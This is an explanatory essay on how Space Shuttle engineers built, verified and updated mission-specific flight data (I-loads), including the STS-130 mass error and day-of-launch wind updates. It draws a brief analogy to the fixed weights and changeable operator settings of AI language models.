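# Mission-specific data as a hazard in Shuttle and launch-vehicle software, and the settings around fixed AI model weights

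## Fixed programs and the data that change around them

Software that has passed every test can still fail because of a number someone loads into it afterwards. Launch vehicles and spacecraft face this risk on every flight, since engineers reuse one program for many missions and load new numbers for each.

These numbers are *mission data*, values loaded into a flight program for one flight without changing the program's code. Examples include the payload's mass and the angles at which the vehicle should point as it climbs. The Space Shuttle programme called such a value an *I-load*, short for initialization load. The code and mission data in the vehicle's computers together make up the *flight load*. One wrong entry in it can ruin a mission. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit because of a single mistyped constant. The software operated correctly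 on the numbers it had, and Leveson stresses in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that it did not fail.

### One routine, two missions

Suppose a rocket's computer contains a steering routine that runs many times a second. The routine reads the time since liftoff, looks up in a table how many degrees above the horizon the nose should point at that moment, and swivels the engines to bring the nose closer to that angle. When the time falls between two rows, it interpolates. Mission A carries a light satellite and Mission B a heavy one, so they need different paths, and the engineers supply two tables (with invented numbers here):

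| Seconds after liftoff | Mission A, degrees | Mission B, degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 | 75 | 80 |
| 60 | 55 | 64 |
| 90 | 40 | 50 |
| 120 | 30 | 38 |

At 45 seconds the routine steers for 65 degrees on Mission A and 72 degrees on Mission B. Both flights run the same code, and only the data in the tables differs. A test with Mission A's table can show that the lookup and interpolation work, but not whether 64 degrees is the right angle for the heavier vehicle after a minute.

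The boundary between program and data is partly a matter of convention. Instructions and table entries are both strings of bits in the computer's memory, and organizations draw the line by deciding which changes must go through the full process for new software. A footnote in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes I-loads as "not strictly a part of the flight software", although the software would not run properly without them. The committee's outside review of the Shuttle's software did not consider how NASA determined, controlled or tested these values.

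Spriggs (2016), in *COTS display certification*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, described a legal requirement in British air traffic control to treat the data that configure a general-purpose program as, in effect, software too, so the safety arguments have to cover both. *Data integrity*, a paper on safety systems, objects to treating data as simply an aspect of software, because engineers who do so underestimate data errors and often leave data out of their hazard analysis. The disagreement seems to be mostly about labels, since both sources reject scrutinizing the code thoroughly and the data only a little.

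### Why engineers build programs this way

For *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, Spector and Gifford interviewed the IBM team that wrote the Shuttle's main flight software. For the first flight, when virtually all the code was new, about 50 people spent two years testing guidance, navigation and control, and built about 1,000 test cases. That is roughly 100 person-years, not counting payload operations and the operating system. IBM had too many flights and too few people to repeat this for every launch, so on later flights its testers concentrated on what had changed. Major releases of the code, which NASA called *operational increments*, came about once a year. Each took up to 28 months to develop, according to the National Research Council, and then served as the base for several missions.

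Some of the numbers also aren't known until shortly before launch. The weather is uncertain until launch day, and payloads change at the last minute. That leaves too little time to rewrite and retest a program, but enough to replace a few values.

IBM therefore designed the software so that engineers could adapt it mostly by changing data instead of code. The team had access to 8,000 to 10,000 parameters and typically changed 800 to 1,000 16-bit words for a given flight. Tony Macina, the manager of flight operations on the project, gave the ascent control algorithms as a simple example. They are polynomials, formulas of the form *c*₀ + *c*₁*x* + *c*₂*x*² and so on, whose coefficients engineers can change. Once the testers had tried a variety of coefficients and were satisfied that the polynomials met the requirements, Macina said, IBM could change the coefficients from flight to flight "with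 very little need for additional testing".

The argument is partly sound. A polynomial's output varies smoothly with its coefficients, so good results at many trial values are decent evidence about the values in between. They are much weaker evidence about a coefficient outside the tested range, or about several hundred changes acting at once. IBM was evidently concerned about combined changes, since it still simulated all phases of the mission before each flight to make sure the software could fly the vehicle with all of them in place. Jack Clemons, who ran both development and verification, said the team was more or less going "out of the business of verifying code" and into that of verifying new sets of constants. He added that this work was keeping staffing up despite much better testing tools. Reusing the code saved a great deal, though less than one might expect given that the code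 stayed the same.

The same design is used wherever a general program must serve many particular cases. The *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, calls the case-specific data "configuration data". Its example is an air traffic system set up for one airspace with the positions of its airways, navigation aids and airports. The club's earlier edition, *Data Safety* (2015), opens with the case of a Qantas Boeing 737 that left Perth in May 2014 with incorrect passenger data. The aircraft was nose-heavy, the pilots had to pull back hard to get it off the runway, and it exceeded its calculated take-off safety speed by about 25 knots. The rest of the flight passed without incident.

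### Three kinds of data fault

Data can be wrong in different ways, and a check that catches one fault can miss another completely.

A *copying error* puts a wrong value into the computer even though the engineers worked out the right one. For example, Mission B's entry for 60 seconds should be 64, but someone types 54. The remedy is to compare the entered data with the source. Lind (2011), in *Double-check the data you enter*, advises having at least two people enter the same data from paper records and then comparing the files. A machine can make the comparison in later steps. A NASA rule requires a readout of the memory or of a checksum after every upload of flight software or configuration files. (A checksum is a short number computed from a whole file, and it almost always changes if any part of the file does.) But a comparison can't detect errors that were already in the version it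 starts from. If the 54 was in the file when the computer calculated the checksum, the readout will match even though the value is wrong. One definition of data integrity in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance has the same limit, because it covers only corruption or alteration after the original data entry.

A *specification error* is a wrong value that everybody copies faithfully. Suppose an analyst calculates Mission B's table from the mass of a lighter satellite. Two typists would enter the same values, the checksum would match, and the rocket would still fly the wrong path. The guidance distinguishes verifying data, which establishes that the output of a process is correct and consistent with its inputs, from validating data, which establishes that they suit their intended use. Only validation can expose the wrong mass. A second analyst might derive the table from the satellite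 maker's documents, or a simulation with the real mass might show the vehicle missing its orbit. In its tables of methods, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2024) recommends a check by a separate person or system only at the upper two of four levels of rigour, presumably because doing the work twice costs a lot.

An *untested value* is right for the mission, but nobody has ever run the code with it or with anything like it. For example, Mission C might need the nose five degrees below the horizon late in the climb. Its table holds −5, and the steering routine has a bug that drops minus signs. No earlier table contained a negative angle, so no earlier test or flight could have revealed the bug. Proofreading or recalculating the table won't reveal it either, because −5 is correct, so someone has to run the code with that value. This could fairly be called a fault in the code, but it belongs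 with the data faults because the bug does no harm until the data change, and the people who approve a new table may see no reason to reopen a program that has flown many times. The 2026 guidance added the principle that developers must keep up their safety assurance through all changes, reuse and re-purposing.

Engineers also rely on more general defences that apply to several of these faults. One is a *range check*, which tests whether a value lies between set limits. It is easy to add but also easy to overrate, because it shows only that a value is possible. With limits of 0 and 90 degrees, it would reject an entry of 640 in Mission B's table but accept the mistyped 54, and it would also accept 46. A stricter rule, that the angle must never rise from one row to the next, would reject 46 because the following entry is 50, but it would still accept 54. The limits of 0 and 90 would also reject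 Mission C's −5, which is correct.

*Default values* can make a fault harder to notice. A default is the value a program uses when nobody supplies one. If Mission B's table lacks an entry and the program fills the gap with Mission A's, the value will be wrong for this flight even though it is in range and well tested. Comparing the new data with the previous version, another method in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's tables, would help here, provided someone also has a list of the entries that should have changed.

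*Independent verification and validation* (IV&V) is the checking of software by an organization separate from the one that built it. Intermetrics did this for the Shuttle's primary and backup flight software. IV&V could in principle find any of the faults above, but only if the checkers' assignment includes the mission data and they have access to the sources of its values.

*Testing as flown* means testing the exact combination of code and data that the vehicle will use in flight. Leveson includes it among the safety constraints in her analysis of the Titan loss. This fits her general argument that safety is a property of a whole system, so nobody can judge a plant safe by examining one valve, or a software module safe without considering its particular use. Testing as flown is the obvious way to find an untested value. It can also expose copying and specification errors, as long as the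 simulator's model of the vehicle comes from a source other than the data under test. If the simulator takes the satellite's mass from the analyst's mistaken figure, the test won't reveal the mistake.

### Fixed weights and changeable settings

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have a similar division. Their fixed part is the *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training, which stay the same between releases. The *settings* are everything that the operator, the company running the model, can change without changing the weights. Much of what changes is text, whereas in a rocket the numbers change and the instructions stay fixed.

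The *system prompt* is text from the operator that the model reads before the user's message. It might contain instructions to answer briefly or decline certain requests. *Sampling settings*, such as temperature and top-p, are numbers that control how the next token (a word or piece of a word) is drawn from the probabilities the model calculates. *Reasoning effort* controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Operators also decide how much of a long conversation to keep in the model's input, and they run the weights on serving software, which can have bugs. The *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its tools, context and instructions, such as the program that lets a coding assistant open files and run tests.

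One set of weights can serve as a bank's help desk or a programming assistant, depending on its settings, much as one steering routine can fly two missions with different data. Training a model takes far more time and money than editing a paragraph of instructions, and a similar difference exists between writing flight software and changing its mission data. An operator can edit the instructions on any day without changing the model's name, so tests run last month may not have covered the current settings.

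The three faults have at least rough counterparts in the settings around a fixed model. An operator can paste in an outdated version of a system prompt, write an ill-judged instruction and deploy it exactly as written, or choose a sensible level of reasoning effort that nobody has tried with the current harness. It is less clear that the remedies carry over, because an engineer can calculate the intended value of a pitch angle and check the table against it, but a sentence in a system prompt has no such value. Which of the checks on flight data would work on these settings, and where does the comparison fail?

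## How the Shuttle's data were built and checked for each flight

NASA set out its checks on the Shuttle's flight data in NSTS 08271, a requirements document of November 1991 that the National Research Council reprinted in its 1993 report. One I-load, the mass used for the Orbital Maneuvering System (OMS), can illustrate how these checks worked. The OMS was a set of engines, smaller than the main engines, with their own propellant. During ascent, the autopilot tilted the main engines to keep the vehicle balanced as its centre of gravity moved, and it used the OMS mass and several others to estimate where that centre was. The correct OMS mass depended on how much OMS propellant the mission would burn during ascent, so engineers had to recalculate it for each flight.

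### Proposal and approval

The Mission Operations Directorate at Johnson Space Center, which planned the flights, defined the I-loads. The sponsor of a value wrote a Data Change Request to get it into the flight load, and presented the request to the Shuttle Avionics Software Control Board. The board met weekly, and NASA's safety and quality office had a vote on it. Each I-load had an owner, who had to audit the value before the board approved it.

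In *Space Shuttle Ascent Flight Design Process*, Picka and Glenn count about 10,050 I-loads submitted for a single mission. Their team, which designed the Shuttle's ascents, was responsible for about 1,650 of these, or 16 percent. On the standard schedule, it had roughly seven weeks to design or select the values and check them. Because some values depended on others, engineers first settled the I-loads for a normal ascent, then those for aborts, and finally those for the crew's displays. Automated tools compared the resulting trajectories with the vehicle's certified limits.

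DeMasie and Muratore, in *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems In-Flight Software Testing*, give a much lower figure of "over 6000" mission-specific parameters, but don't define what they counted. The two papers' totals probably cover different things. A table with twenty entries could be counted as one parameter or twenty I-loads, and a total could include every value submitted or only those particular to the mission. Growth in the software could also explain some of the gap, but less convincingly, because IBM's engineers were citing 8,000 to 10,000 parameters in the 1980s.

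The owner's audit was probably the best chance in the 1991 process to catch a specification error, because the owner understood how the value should follow from the mission. The audit could also catch a mistake in copying the result onto the request. The board's members could ask whether a change made sense, but they are unlikely to have recalculated the numbers. Owners were not always independent of the calculation, however. From 1998 the ascent designers shared management of I-loads with the systems integration organization, so one of the two owners came from the group that had calculated the values.

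Picka and Glenn describe two schedules from the later years of the programme. The second came out of an effort, mostly between 1998 and 2002, to make planning for Space Station missions more flexible. The figures are days before launch:

| Step | Standard schedule | Space Station schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Designers receive mission and vehicle data | 303 | 198 |
| Panel agrees ground rules for the design | 288 | 178 |
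| Designers submit I-loads | 233 | 128 |
| Board approves I-loads | 210 | 105 |
| Crew simulator and mission control receive their loads | 127 | 29 |
| Mission-specific training can begin | 126 | 28 |

NSTS 08271 used an earlier calendar. Contractors built a first version of the mission's load in an "engineering cycle" 161 days before launch, and the load meant for flight in a "flight cycle" 77 days before launch. Those dates are for building loads, whereas most of the dates in the table are for designing and approving values, so the two calendars can't be merged.

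### Two builds of the same load

Once the board had approved the OMS mass, the operations contractor had to get it into the computers' memory along with thousands of other values. The contractor took the latest operational increment, added the I-loads, the telemetry formats and any late code corrections, and produced a load for the Orbiter's mass memory.

IBM then rebuilt the primary flight software for the mission, and Rockwell rebuilt the backup software, which it had developed. They compared their results with the operations contractor's bit for bit and reported any unexpected difference. IBM also built its own copy of the complete mass memory load and compared that. The operations contractor and IBM separately processed the data for the vehicle's cargo systems, checked syntax and consistency, and compared the products.

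Parallel builds are a strong defence against copying errors. If a technician at the operations contractor had dropped a digit from the OMS mass, IBM's load would have differed from the contractor's. But both teams started from the same approved value, so if the board had approved a wrong mass, the two loads would have matched. The comparison also couldn't reveal an untested value, because nobody had run the software yet.

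The two builds were also not fully independent. The companies that developed the flight software maintained all the tools that could affect the finished loads, and the operations contractor received its build tools with each new increment. A bug in a shared tool could have put the same wrong entry into both builds. The operations contractor was also related to the company that developed the backup software. The National Research Council noted that the contractor was a division of Rockwell working with several subcontractors, although its staff in Houston were separate from the Rockwell team in Downey, California, that wrote the backup software.

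After the contractors had built the flight-cycle load, the owners audited their I-loads a second time. An owner who looked up the OMS mass in the finished load could find an error that both builds shared, or notice that the mission had changed since the board approved the figure.

### Flying the load on the ground

The next step was to run the software with its new data. NASA numbered its software tests by level. Tests up to Level 7 covered an operational increment while IBM and Rockwell were still developing it, and Level 8 tests covered the individual mission. The Level 8 tests used the final load from the 77-day cycle, including the mission's own I-loads. Testers ran this load on computers equivalent to the Orbiter's, connected to a mainframe that simulated the vehicle and its surroundings. The tests therefore used the same code and data as the flight, but the rest of the vehicle consisted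 of mathematical models, and the simulation did not run in real time.

Level 8 was the main formal defence against untested values. If the OMS mass for a mission fell outside the range of earlier flights and exposed a bug, the simulated ascent could show it. The operations contractor and IBM each prepared and ran similar but not identical tests, so one team might reach a condition that the other had missed.

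The tests could also find a specification error, but only if the simulator's data about the vehicle came from a different source than the I-loads. NSTS 08271 gives some reason to doubt that they did. The process that prepared the I-loads also supplied the simulator's initial conditions and the data for its models, and both test teams received identical conditions. A wrong propellant figure could therefore have reached both the I-load and the simulator.

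People checked the test results by hand. DeMasie and Muratore, who worked in the NASA division that managed this testing, describe more than 40 people working through a 77-day test schedule for a flight. The staff printed the results as stacks of paper plots, waited a day for them to arrive, and checked the slopes and limits of the curves with a pencil and straight-edge. Most tests turned up few anomalies. DeMasie and Muratore call the work boring, tedious and stressful, and report that engineers left at an extremely high rate. Their division was introducing an expert system, the Criteria Checker, to compare the curves with documented limits automatically. This would have made the check quicker and more consistent, but it would still have tested only whether the output was within range.

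The load then went to facilities with more realistic hardware. According to Smith, Fouts and Mesmer's *Development and Implementation of the Verification Process for the Shuttle Avionics System*, the Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory had a complete set of flight-type avionics and cabling. Before a test there, engineers plotted the results they expected from separate simulations, then investigated any disagreement afterwards. This was better than checking limits, which only showed whether a result was in an acceptable range. They also ran the primary and backup software through the same ascents and descents and compared them at key points. Since different companies had written the two programs, a disagreement could reveal a bug that a new value had triggered in one of them. The comparison was less useful for catching a wrong I-load, which could cause the same error in both programs.

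Crews meanwhile practised the mission in the Shuttle Mission Simulator with the actual flight load. NASA did not count this as formal verification, but it reviewed any problems that came up, and the training did find serious faults. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes a session in September 1981 in which all the primary computers froze while the crew of the second Shuttle flight practised an emergency landing in Spain. Two engine failures in quick succession had restarted a routine before it had finished its first pass, and the program jumped to an arbitrary place in the code. The first mission had already flown with this bug. The fault was in the code, not the I-load, but it resembles an untested value because nobody had run the program under that condition before.

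Such facilities can miss faults, as they did before STS-126 in 2008. During that flight, a change introduced with a new operational increment caused the Orbiter to issue incorrect commands to its communications equipment. Rutishauser (2008), of NASA's Flight Software Office, reported that the crew simulator had not exposed the problem because it used a simplified model of the hardware interface. Symptoms did appear in the avionics laboratory, but staff attributed them to old problems with the laboratory's hardware and did not write them up. The laboratory's procedures also included resetting equipment between runs, which helped hide the error. Rutishauser (2009) listed removing those resets among the remedies, so that tests would follow the sequence of a real flight. This was again not an I-load error, but the I-loads went through the same laboratory and simulator, so their tests had the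 same weaknesses.

### The last checks before launch

About three weeks before launch, NASA held a Software Readiness Review to go over the Level 8 results, IBM's parallel tests and any remaining software problems. A Flight Readiness Review for the whole vehicle followed about a week later, with another session about two days before launch. Every organization that had prepared the flight software had to certify that its work was complete and that it knew of no problem affecting safety or the mission. The reviews were valuable because they made people disclose and settle what they already knew, including odd test results that someone might otherwise have ignored, though meetings like these rarely discover a wrong number in a table.

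Five days before launch, technicians read out the contents of the Orbiter's mass memory units, which were magnetic tapes. The operations contractor compared the readout bit for bit with its own baseline load, and IBM did the same with the load it had built in parallel. NASA would not authorize the flight until someone had explained every difference. These comparisons caught errors in the last transfer to the vehicle, as well as unapproved changes.

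An accident in August 1991 shows why the step was worth having. A technician preparing an Aries research rocket at Cape Canaveral hit the wrong key and loaded ground-test software into its guidance unit, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Wrong Computer Program Sent Rocket Astray*. The rocket headed south instead of northeast, and controllers had to destroy it 23 seconds after launch. Printouts had shown the error, but nobody checked them. The Shuttle's rule would have made the printouts much harder to ignore, because it required two organizations to make the comparison and linked the result to permission to fly.

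### Changing an approved value

Missions kept changing after the board had approved their I-loads. A payload might gain weight, or the runways at an abort landing site might be redesignated. If a launch slipped into a new calendar year, time-dependent guidance and navigation values had to change. Before STS-91, the designers had to assess what would happen if NASA removed a payload of about 7,000 pounds.

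When such a change made an approved value unsuitable, the team needed an *I-load patch*. The team formally submitted the new value, and other engineers verified it independently. The software organization then built a new version of the mission's software, and testers ran it in the software facility and the avionics laboratory before it flew. Requiring a new build and new tests for even a small change was slow and expensive, but it prevented anyone from treating a change as too small to matter.

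Unplanned patches to the ascent values were peaking in 2001. NASA reduced the need for them partly by starting the design later, as in the Space Station schedule, and partly by letting engineers send more values to the vehicle on launch day. The later start meant fewer revisions and so fewer opportunities for a mistake. It also cut the time between approval and launch from 210 days to 105, which left less time to find any mistake that got through.

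Picka and Glenn's team had two other tools for keeping track of changes. The first was the Design Impact Form, on which the team recorded any change identified in the programme. The form went to the lead engineers, who used a checklist to work out how the change affected their procedures, software and training. The team entered these effects in a database and tracked each resulting task until it was finished. Because all the lead engineers could see the entries, they could spot indirect effects. For instance, a change to the abort trajectories might require new work on range safety, the protection of people on the ground. The database collected thousands of records between 1994 and 2011. Its main use against data faults was to prevent a common kind of specification error, in which a value is correct for an out-of-date version of the mission.

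The second tool was the anomaly report. To open one, an engineer only had to describe what had gone wrong and add some basic tracking information. The team could close a report only after correcting the immediate problem and acting to prevent a recurrence. The team documented hundreds of problems this way, most of them small. Picka and Glenn say only a handful were serious, but they do not describe these.

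Some of their advice to future programmes seems to come from such reports. They recommend strict checks that transferred data have arrived and belong to the right mission. They also advise against derived I-loads, which are values that ground software calculates from other values before loading. These had reduced the amount of onboard code, but they required more audits and checking of patches.

### The OMS mass for STS-130

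*Non-Optimal SSME Trim OMS Mass I-Load Selection* (2009), a set of slides about an anomaly, explains how a wrong value for the OMS mass got into the design for STS-130.

A software tool calculated the mass from a file of propellant data, which it read automatically. An engineer with a heavy workload and unclear procedures ran the tool a day before the file arrived. The tool gave no warning and produced a mass of 707.40 slugs (about 10,300 kilograms) instead of the correct 587.06 slugs (about 8,600 kilograms), because it had not subtracted the propellant that the OMS would burn during ascent. The next day, following the standard procedure, someone entered the burn by hand into the trajectory simulation. This made the simulated trajectory valid, which helped hide the mistake in the I-load. When a second version of the propellant file arrived, the engineer saw that it matched the first and did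 not rerun the tool, unaware that the tool had never read the first version.

The mass was 20 percent too high, but the trajectories stayed within approved tolerances, and the error passed the flight designers' own quality checks. Their procedures included an optional manual calculation, but nobody did it because it was complicated and the tool was supposed to make it unnecessary.

Boeing found the error in a separate assessment it carried out between the submission of the I-loads and their approval. Its engineers questioned how the flight designers had calculated the mass. The designers recomputed it and got a value close to Boeing's. The board approved the corrected I-load on schedule on 21 May 2009.

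If Boeing had missed the error, the later checks would probably have missed it too. Both contractors would have built 707.40 into their loads, and the readout at the launch pad would have matched. The value's owner would have found the same number in the load and the approved list. Level 8 tests might have prompted a question, but the designers' simulations had already looked normal with this value. Boeing caught the error by independently calculating the value from the mission's data. NSTS 08271 had required the value's owner to do an audit, but the audit did not have to include a second calculation.

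According to the slides, the original value would have been acceptable to fly, and the existing checks made an "unflyable" value unlikely to get through. That seems reasonable, since a mass value wrong enough to endanger the vehicle should usually have pushed some trajectory outside its limits. It also means a Shuttle could have flown with a wrong I-load without anyone noticing, so a long run of successful flights is only modest evidence that the data were right.

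The flight designers changed the tool to warn the user about missing propellant data and decided to run it twice, once after each delivery. They also had engineers write the key inputs into a checklist. Picka and Glenn give similar advice in general terms, warning against "single pushbutton" design methods and recommending checkpoints where a person can step in.

### How far outsiders examined the process

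Reviewers from outside the Shuttle programme examined the I-loads much less closely than Boeing did as a contractor within it. NASA had asked the National Research Council's committee to cover the entire development process, through to "final machine loading", but the committee left out the handling of I-loads and gave no reason in its footnote. It therefore wasn't judging the mission data when it found that the flight software and the processes behind it were of very high quality, though not as good as they should be.

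Intermetrics, the contractor for independent verification and validation, had checked some of this work. According to the National Research Council, the duties it lost when cuts reduced its staff on the work from 40 to 24 included the reconfiguration of the software for each mission, the software tools, and change requests that converted I-loads into another class of constant, called K-loads. NASA had planned to end the contract in 1992, but the Council's committee persuaded it to continue the work in its reduced form. The contractor also continued to report to the Shuttle Program Office, although the General Accounting Office, the auditor for the US Congress, had recommended in 1991 that such checkers be outside that office's control.

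NSTS 08271 calls for some caution as evidence. It describes what people were supposed to do, and the committee considered it far from complete. It also labels the checks at almost every step "embedded" verification and validation, a term that, according to the committee, the Program Office had recently coined as part of its argument for doing without independent checkers. The Program Office therefore had every reason to want the internal checks to look thorough. The specific steps are still credible, particularly because Picka and Glenn describe much of the same process twenty years later, but they were insiders as well.

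Independent analysis had found bad I-loads earlier, when the engineering company TRW studied the flight control software for the 1977 Approach and Landing Tests, in which a Shuttle without main engines glided down from the back of a Boeing 747. TRW's analyses of how the software would behave uncovered I-load errors that would have caused unexpected and unwanted responses, according to Lee (1977), in *Independent Evaluation of Shuttle Flight Control System*. IBM also adopted TRW's method of matching each changed I-load with the way to verify it. Even so, the flights exposed the software to a wider range of conditions than testing had. Several times the computers tried to divide by zero or take the square root of a negative number, which nobody had predicted from the testing.

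NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) gives some reason to worry that checks were becoming less thorough. It warned that past success was making people too comfortable with risk and that the programme had cut back its "second set of eyes". Its main subject was maintenance, but in the same period the ascent designers were removing hand-offs and quality checks they considered redundant, and they shortened their design period from seven weeks to five. Picka and Glenn maintain that quality did not suffer. The STS-130 error came several years later, and the slides don't connect it with these cuts.

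The evidence that these checks caught errors is strongest for copying errors. Two organizations built the load and compared every bit, then compared it again after it had reached the vehicle, so a simple slip seems unlikely to have survived. The evidence is fair for untested values, since testers ran every mission's real data, though STS-126 shows that they could miss a fault or misread its symptoms. It is weakest for specification errors, where the process depended on someone recalculating a value from separate sources. The Approach and Landing Tests and STS-130 show that this could work, but not how often it failed. The failures would be hard to count now, since part of the record is a public collection of 645 software notes and waivers from 1980 to 1998, which is in the Shuttle archive at ibiblio as a single file without an index.

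## How the Shuttle's steering data were changed on launch day

The Shuttle's flight load took months to prepare, but engineers set some of its most important numbers only a few hours before liftoff. They measured the winds near the launch site, calculated steering tables to suit them and transmitted the tables to the Orbiter on the pad. NASA called this the Day-of-Launch I-Load Update, or DOLILU. Engineers had done most of the checking for this late change in advance.

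### Why the tables depended on the wind

Until the solid rocket boosters separated, the Shuttle used open-loop guidance. Its computers followed fixed tables of pitch and yaw angles, which they looked up by speed at thirty points. Such tables suit the day's wind only if someone has calculated them for that wind. After separation, the computers used closed-loop guidance, repeatedly recalculating the best direction of thrust to reach the target speed, altitude and orbital plane, so they could correct for earlier deviations.

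This first stage of flight was also when wind put the most stress on the structure. The force of the air depends on the dynamic pressure, ½*ρv*², where *ρ* is the density of the air and *v* is the vehicle's speed through it. Dynamic pressure peaked near 35,000 feet, where the Shuttle was moving fast and the air was still fairly dense. The force also depends on the angle at which the air meets the vehicle, and wind changes that angle. If a vehicle is flying at 1,500 feet per second, a crosswind of 100 feet per second shifts the airflow by nearly four degrees. That shift was large compared with the angles the designers aimed for, which were an angle of attack (the up-or-down angle between the vehicle and the oncoming air) of minus four degrees, which reduced the load on the wings, and a sideways angle of zero.

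NASA could instead have calculated the tables well ahead, using the month's average wind. Harrington, in *Space Shuttle Day-of-Launch Trajectory Design Operations*, estimates that this would have cut the chance of launching within limits in February from about 90 to about 30 percent. In July, the chance with the update was close to 100 percent. Analysts got such figures by simulating a launch in each of 150 wind profiles that balloons had measured in a given month and counting the launches that met every limit. The percentages therefore don't cover thunderstorms, technical faults or other reasons for delay.

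The update probably helped the schedule most. Without it, NASA would still have had to check the predicted loads before launch, so it would mostly have postponed launches rather than flown overloaded vehicles. The update also reduced the loads on the flights that went ahead.

### From balloon to steering tables

A flight controller called the Loads and DOLILU Officer ran the process. NASA's *LDO Console Handbook* (2004) made this officer responsible for making sure every site used the same vehicle data, from a package dated eight days before launch. It also lists system checkouts about three weeks before launch and again about two days before, so the teams had already practised with the mission's own data by launch day.

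Air Force staff released the balloons about ten miles south of the launch pads. By 2011, these were the main ones for measuring wind:

| Release, hours and minutes before launch | Main use |
|---|---|
| 6:15 | Final test of the whole system, and second backup for the design |
| 4:50 | Design of the steering tables |
| 3:35 | Further check of the tables, and first backup for the design |
| 2:20 | Last planned check of the loads at high dynamic pressure |
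| 1:08 | Check of the roll manoeuvre just after liftoff |

The preferred balloon was a reflective sphere two metres wide, which radar tracked for about 65 minutes as it rose to 58,000 feet. The tracking data gave the wind's speed and direction every 100 feet. Staff at the Cape removed faulty readings and filled the gaps by interpolation, but they rejected the profile if more than three readings in a row were missing. A longer gap could hide a change in the wind and make an unacceptable launch look safe. Two minutes after the main balloon, they released another that used GPS, in case the radar data were unusable.

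Engineers at Johnson Space Center then designed the tables in two steps, using programs that Harrington (2010), in *Space Shuttle Day-of-Launch Trajectory Design and Verification Operational Concepts*, calls "Shaper" and "Biaser". Shaper was a simple simulation with three degrees of freedom, so it followed the vehicle's path but not its full rotation. It used smoothed wind data that left out features smaller than about 15,000 feet, because these were unlikely to last until launch. It produced draft pitch and yaw tables, the final throttle settings and a short table of winds for the onboard computers.

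Biaser, the second step, was a fuller simulation that included the vehicle's rotation. It used the wind as measured, including its small features, and adjusted the pitch and yaw tables to centre the resulting swings in the airflow angles. The smoothing in the first step kept the basic path from depending on gusts that would be gone by liftoff.

The process set 85 values, less than 1 percent of the roughly 10,050 I-loads for a mission. The 85 values controlled the vehicle's attitude and engine power through the densest part of the atmosphere, so a serious error in them could have been catastrophic.

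### The rules a design had to pass

About 150 rules had to be met before launch. Many applied to the flight that the tables would produce rather than to the tables themselves. Among these, 42 indicators estimated the load at points on the structure, such as the attachments between the Orbiter and the external tank. Other rules defined the combinations of airflow angles and dynamic pressure that the vehicle could withstand at each Mach number, with larger angles allowed at lower pressures.

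The wind would keep changing until liftoff, so a prediction had to be far enough below the limit to allow for the change. To find out how much the wind might change, analysts collected 1,000 pairs of wind profiles, measured either about two hours or about three and a half hours apart. They designed a trajectory for the earlier wind in each pair, simulated it in the later one and recorded how much closer the vehicle came to the limits. From this they calculated an allowance intended to keep the vehicle within a limit 99 percent of the time.

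For a structural load, the teams combined the wind allowance *w* with allowances for variation in the vehicle, *s*, and for gusts, *g*:

margin = limit − (predicted load + √(*w*² + *s*² + *g*²))

Suppose the limit is 100, the predicted load is 80, and the allowances are 9, 6 and 2. The square root of the sum of the allowances' squares is 11, which leaves a margin of 9, so the result is "go". With a predicted load of 92, the margin would be −3, and the officer would have to report "no-go" even though the prediction was under the limit.

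Another group of rules, called *experience rules*, checked whether the trajectory's parameters were within the range that engineers had studied when they certified the vehicle. These rules covered the pitch and yaw tables themselves, the onboard wind table, the angular accelerations and the positions of the engine nozzles. The limits came from a large set of simulated flights. A flight that broke one would be outside the certified range, but not necessarily beyond what the vehicle could withstand, so managers could grant an "exception" if engineers gave a good reason why the flight would still be safe.

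*System rules* set hard limits on things like throttle settings, rates of rotation, the conditions at booster separation and the risk to people on the ground. *Processor-integrity rules* checked whether the simulations had converged on a solution and agreed with one another. If they hadn't, the other results might be meaningless. Waiving a system or processor-integrity rule also required a good reason, and it needed approval at a higher level than an exception did. Harrington does not name the officials at either level.

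The officer also reviewed the results for plausibility. The checklist in NASA's handbook included the expected shape of the throttle curve, with a long dip for a headwind and a short one for a tailwind. It also included confirming that the files on the screen came from the right balloon. Tables for the previous balloon could also have been within limits, so most of the rules would not have caught that mistake.

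### The second team

A separate team at Boeing checked the design with its own software, which its programmers had independently written from the same requirements. The team received the balloon data directly from the Cape, had its own managers, and belonged to a different part of the Shuttle programme from the designers. The safety margins the two teams calculated had to agree within set tolerances before the launch could go ahead.

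The two builds of the ordinary flight load had to match bit for bit, but independently written simulations will differ slightly even when both are right. Someone therefore had to decide in advance how much disagreement was acceptable. Comparing the simulations could expose a programming error in either team's simulation that a comparison of two builds made with shared tools might miss.

It was less useful for catching errors in what the teams shared. Both worked from the same requirements, so both could have correctly implemented a mistaken one. Every site was instructed to use the same vehicle data, which prevented spurious disagreements but meant that a wrong mass in the data package could have affected both results. And the second team evaluated the designers' tables instead of producing its own.

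After the design was frozen, the teams ran another check by simulating the same tables in winds measured by later balloons. If the designers had used the wrong wind profile, the margins would probably have shrunk in these simulations.

### Sending the tables to the Orbiter

The designers passed the approved tables to the guidance officer in Mission Control, who combined them with other recent I-load changes. The *Data Processing System Console Handbook* (Santiago, 2005) describes the next steps. The loads needed a signed release sheet, and the Mission Management Team decided whether to use them. About 90 minutes before launch, controllers sent the values to a buffer in the Orbiter's computers. They checked the buffer's contents before commanding the computers to use the values, a precaution dating from STS-27.

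Staff at Kennedy Space Center then had the computers send back the relevant part of their memory. The guidance officer and engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room compared it with the intended values. If a break in communications spoiled the copy, they repeated the step. Transmission and checking took about half an hour. A later transfer passed the new values to the backup flight software.

The read-back was particularly important because the computers already held a value for every I-load in the update. If part of a transmission had failed, the computers would have kept the older value, even though it was wrong for the day's wind.

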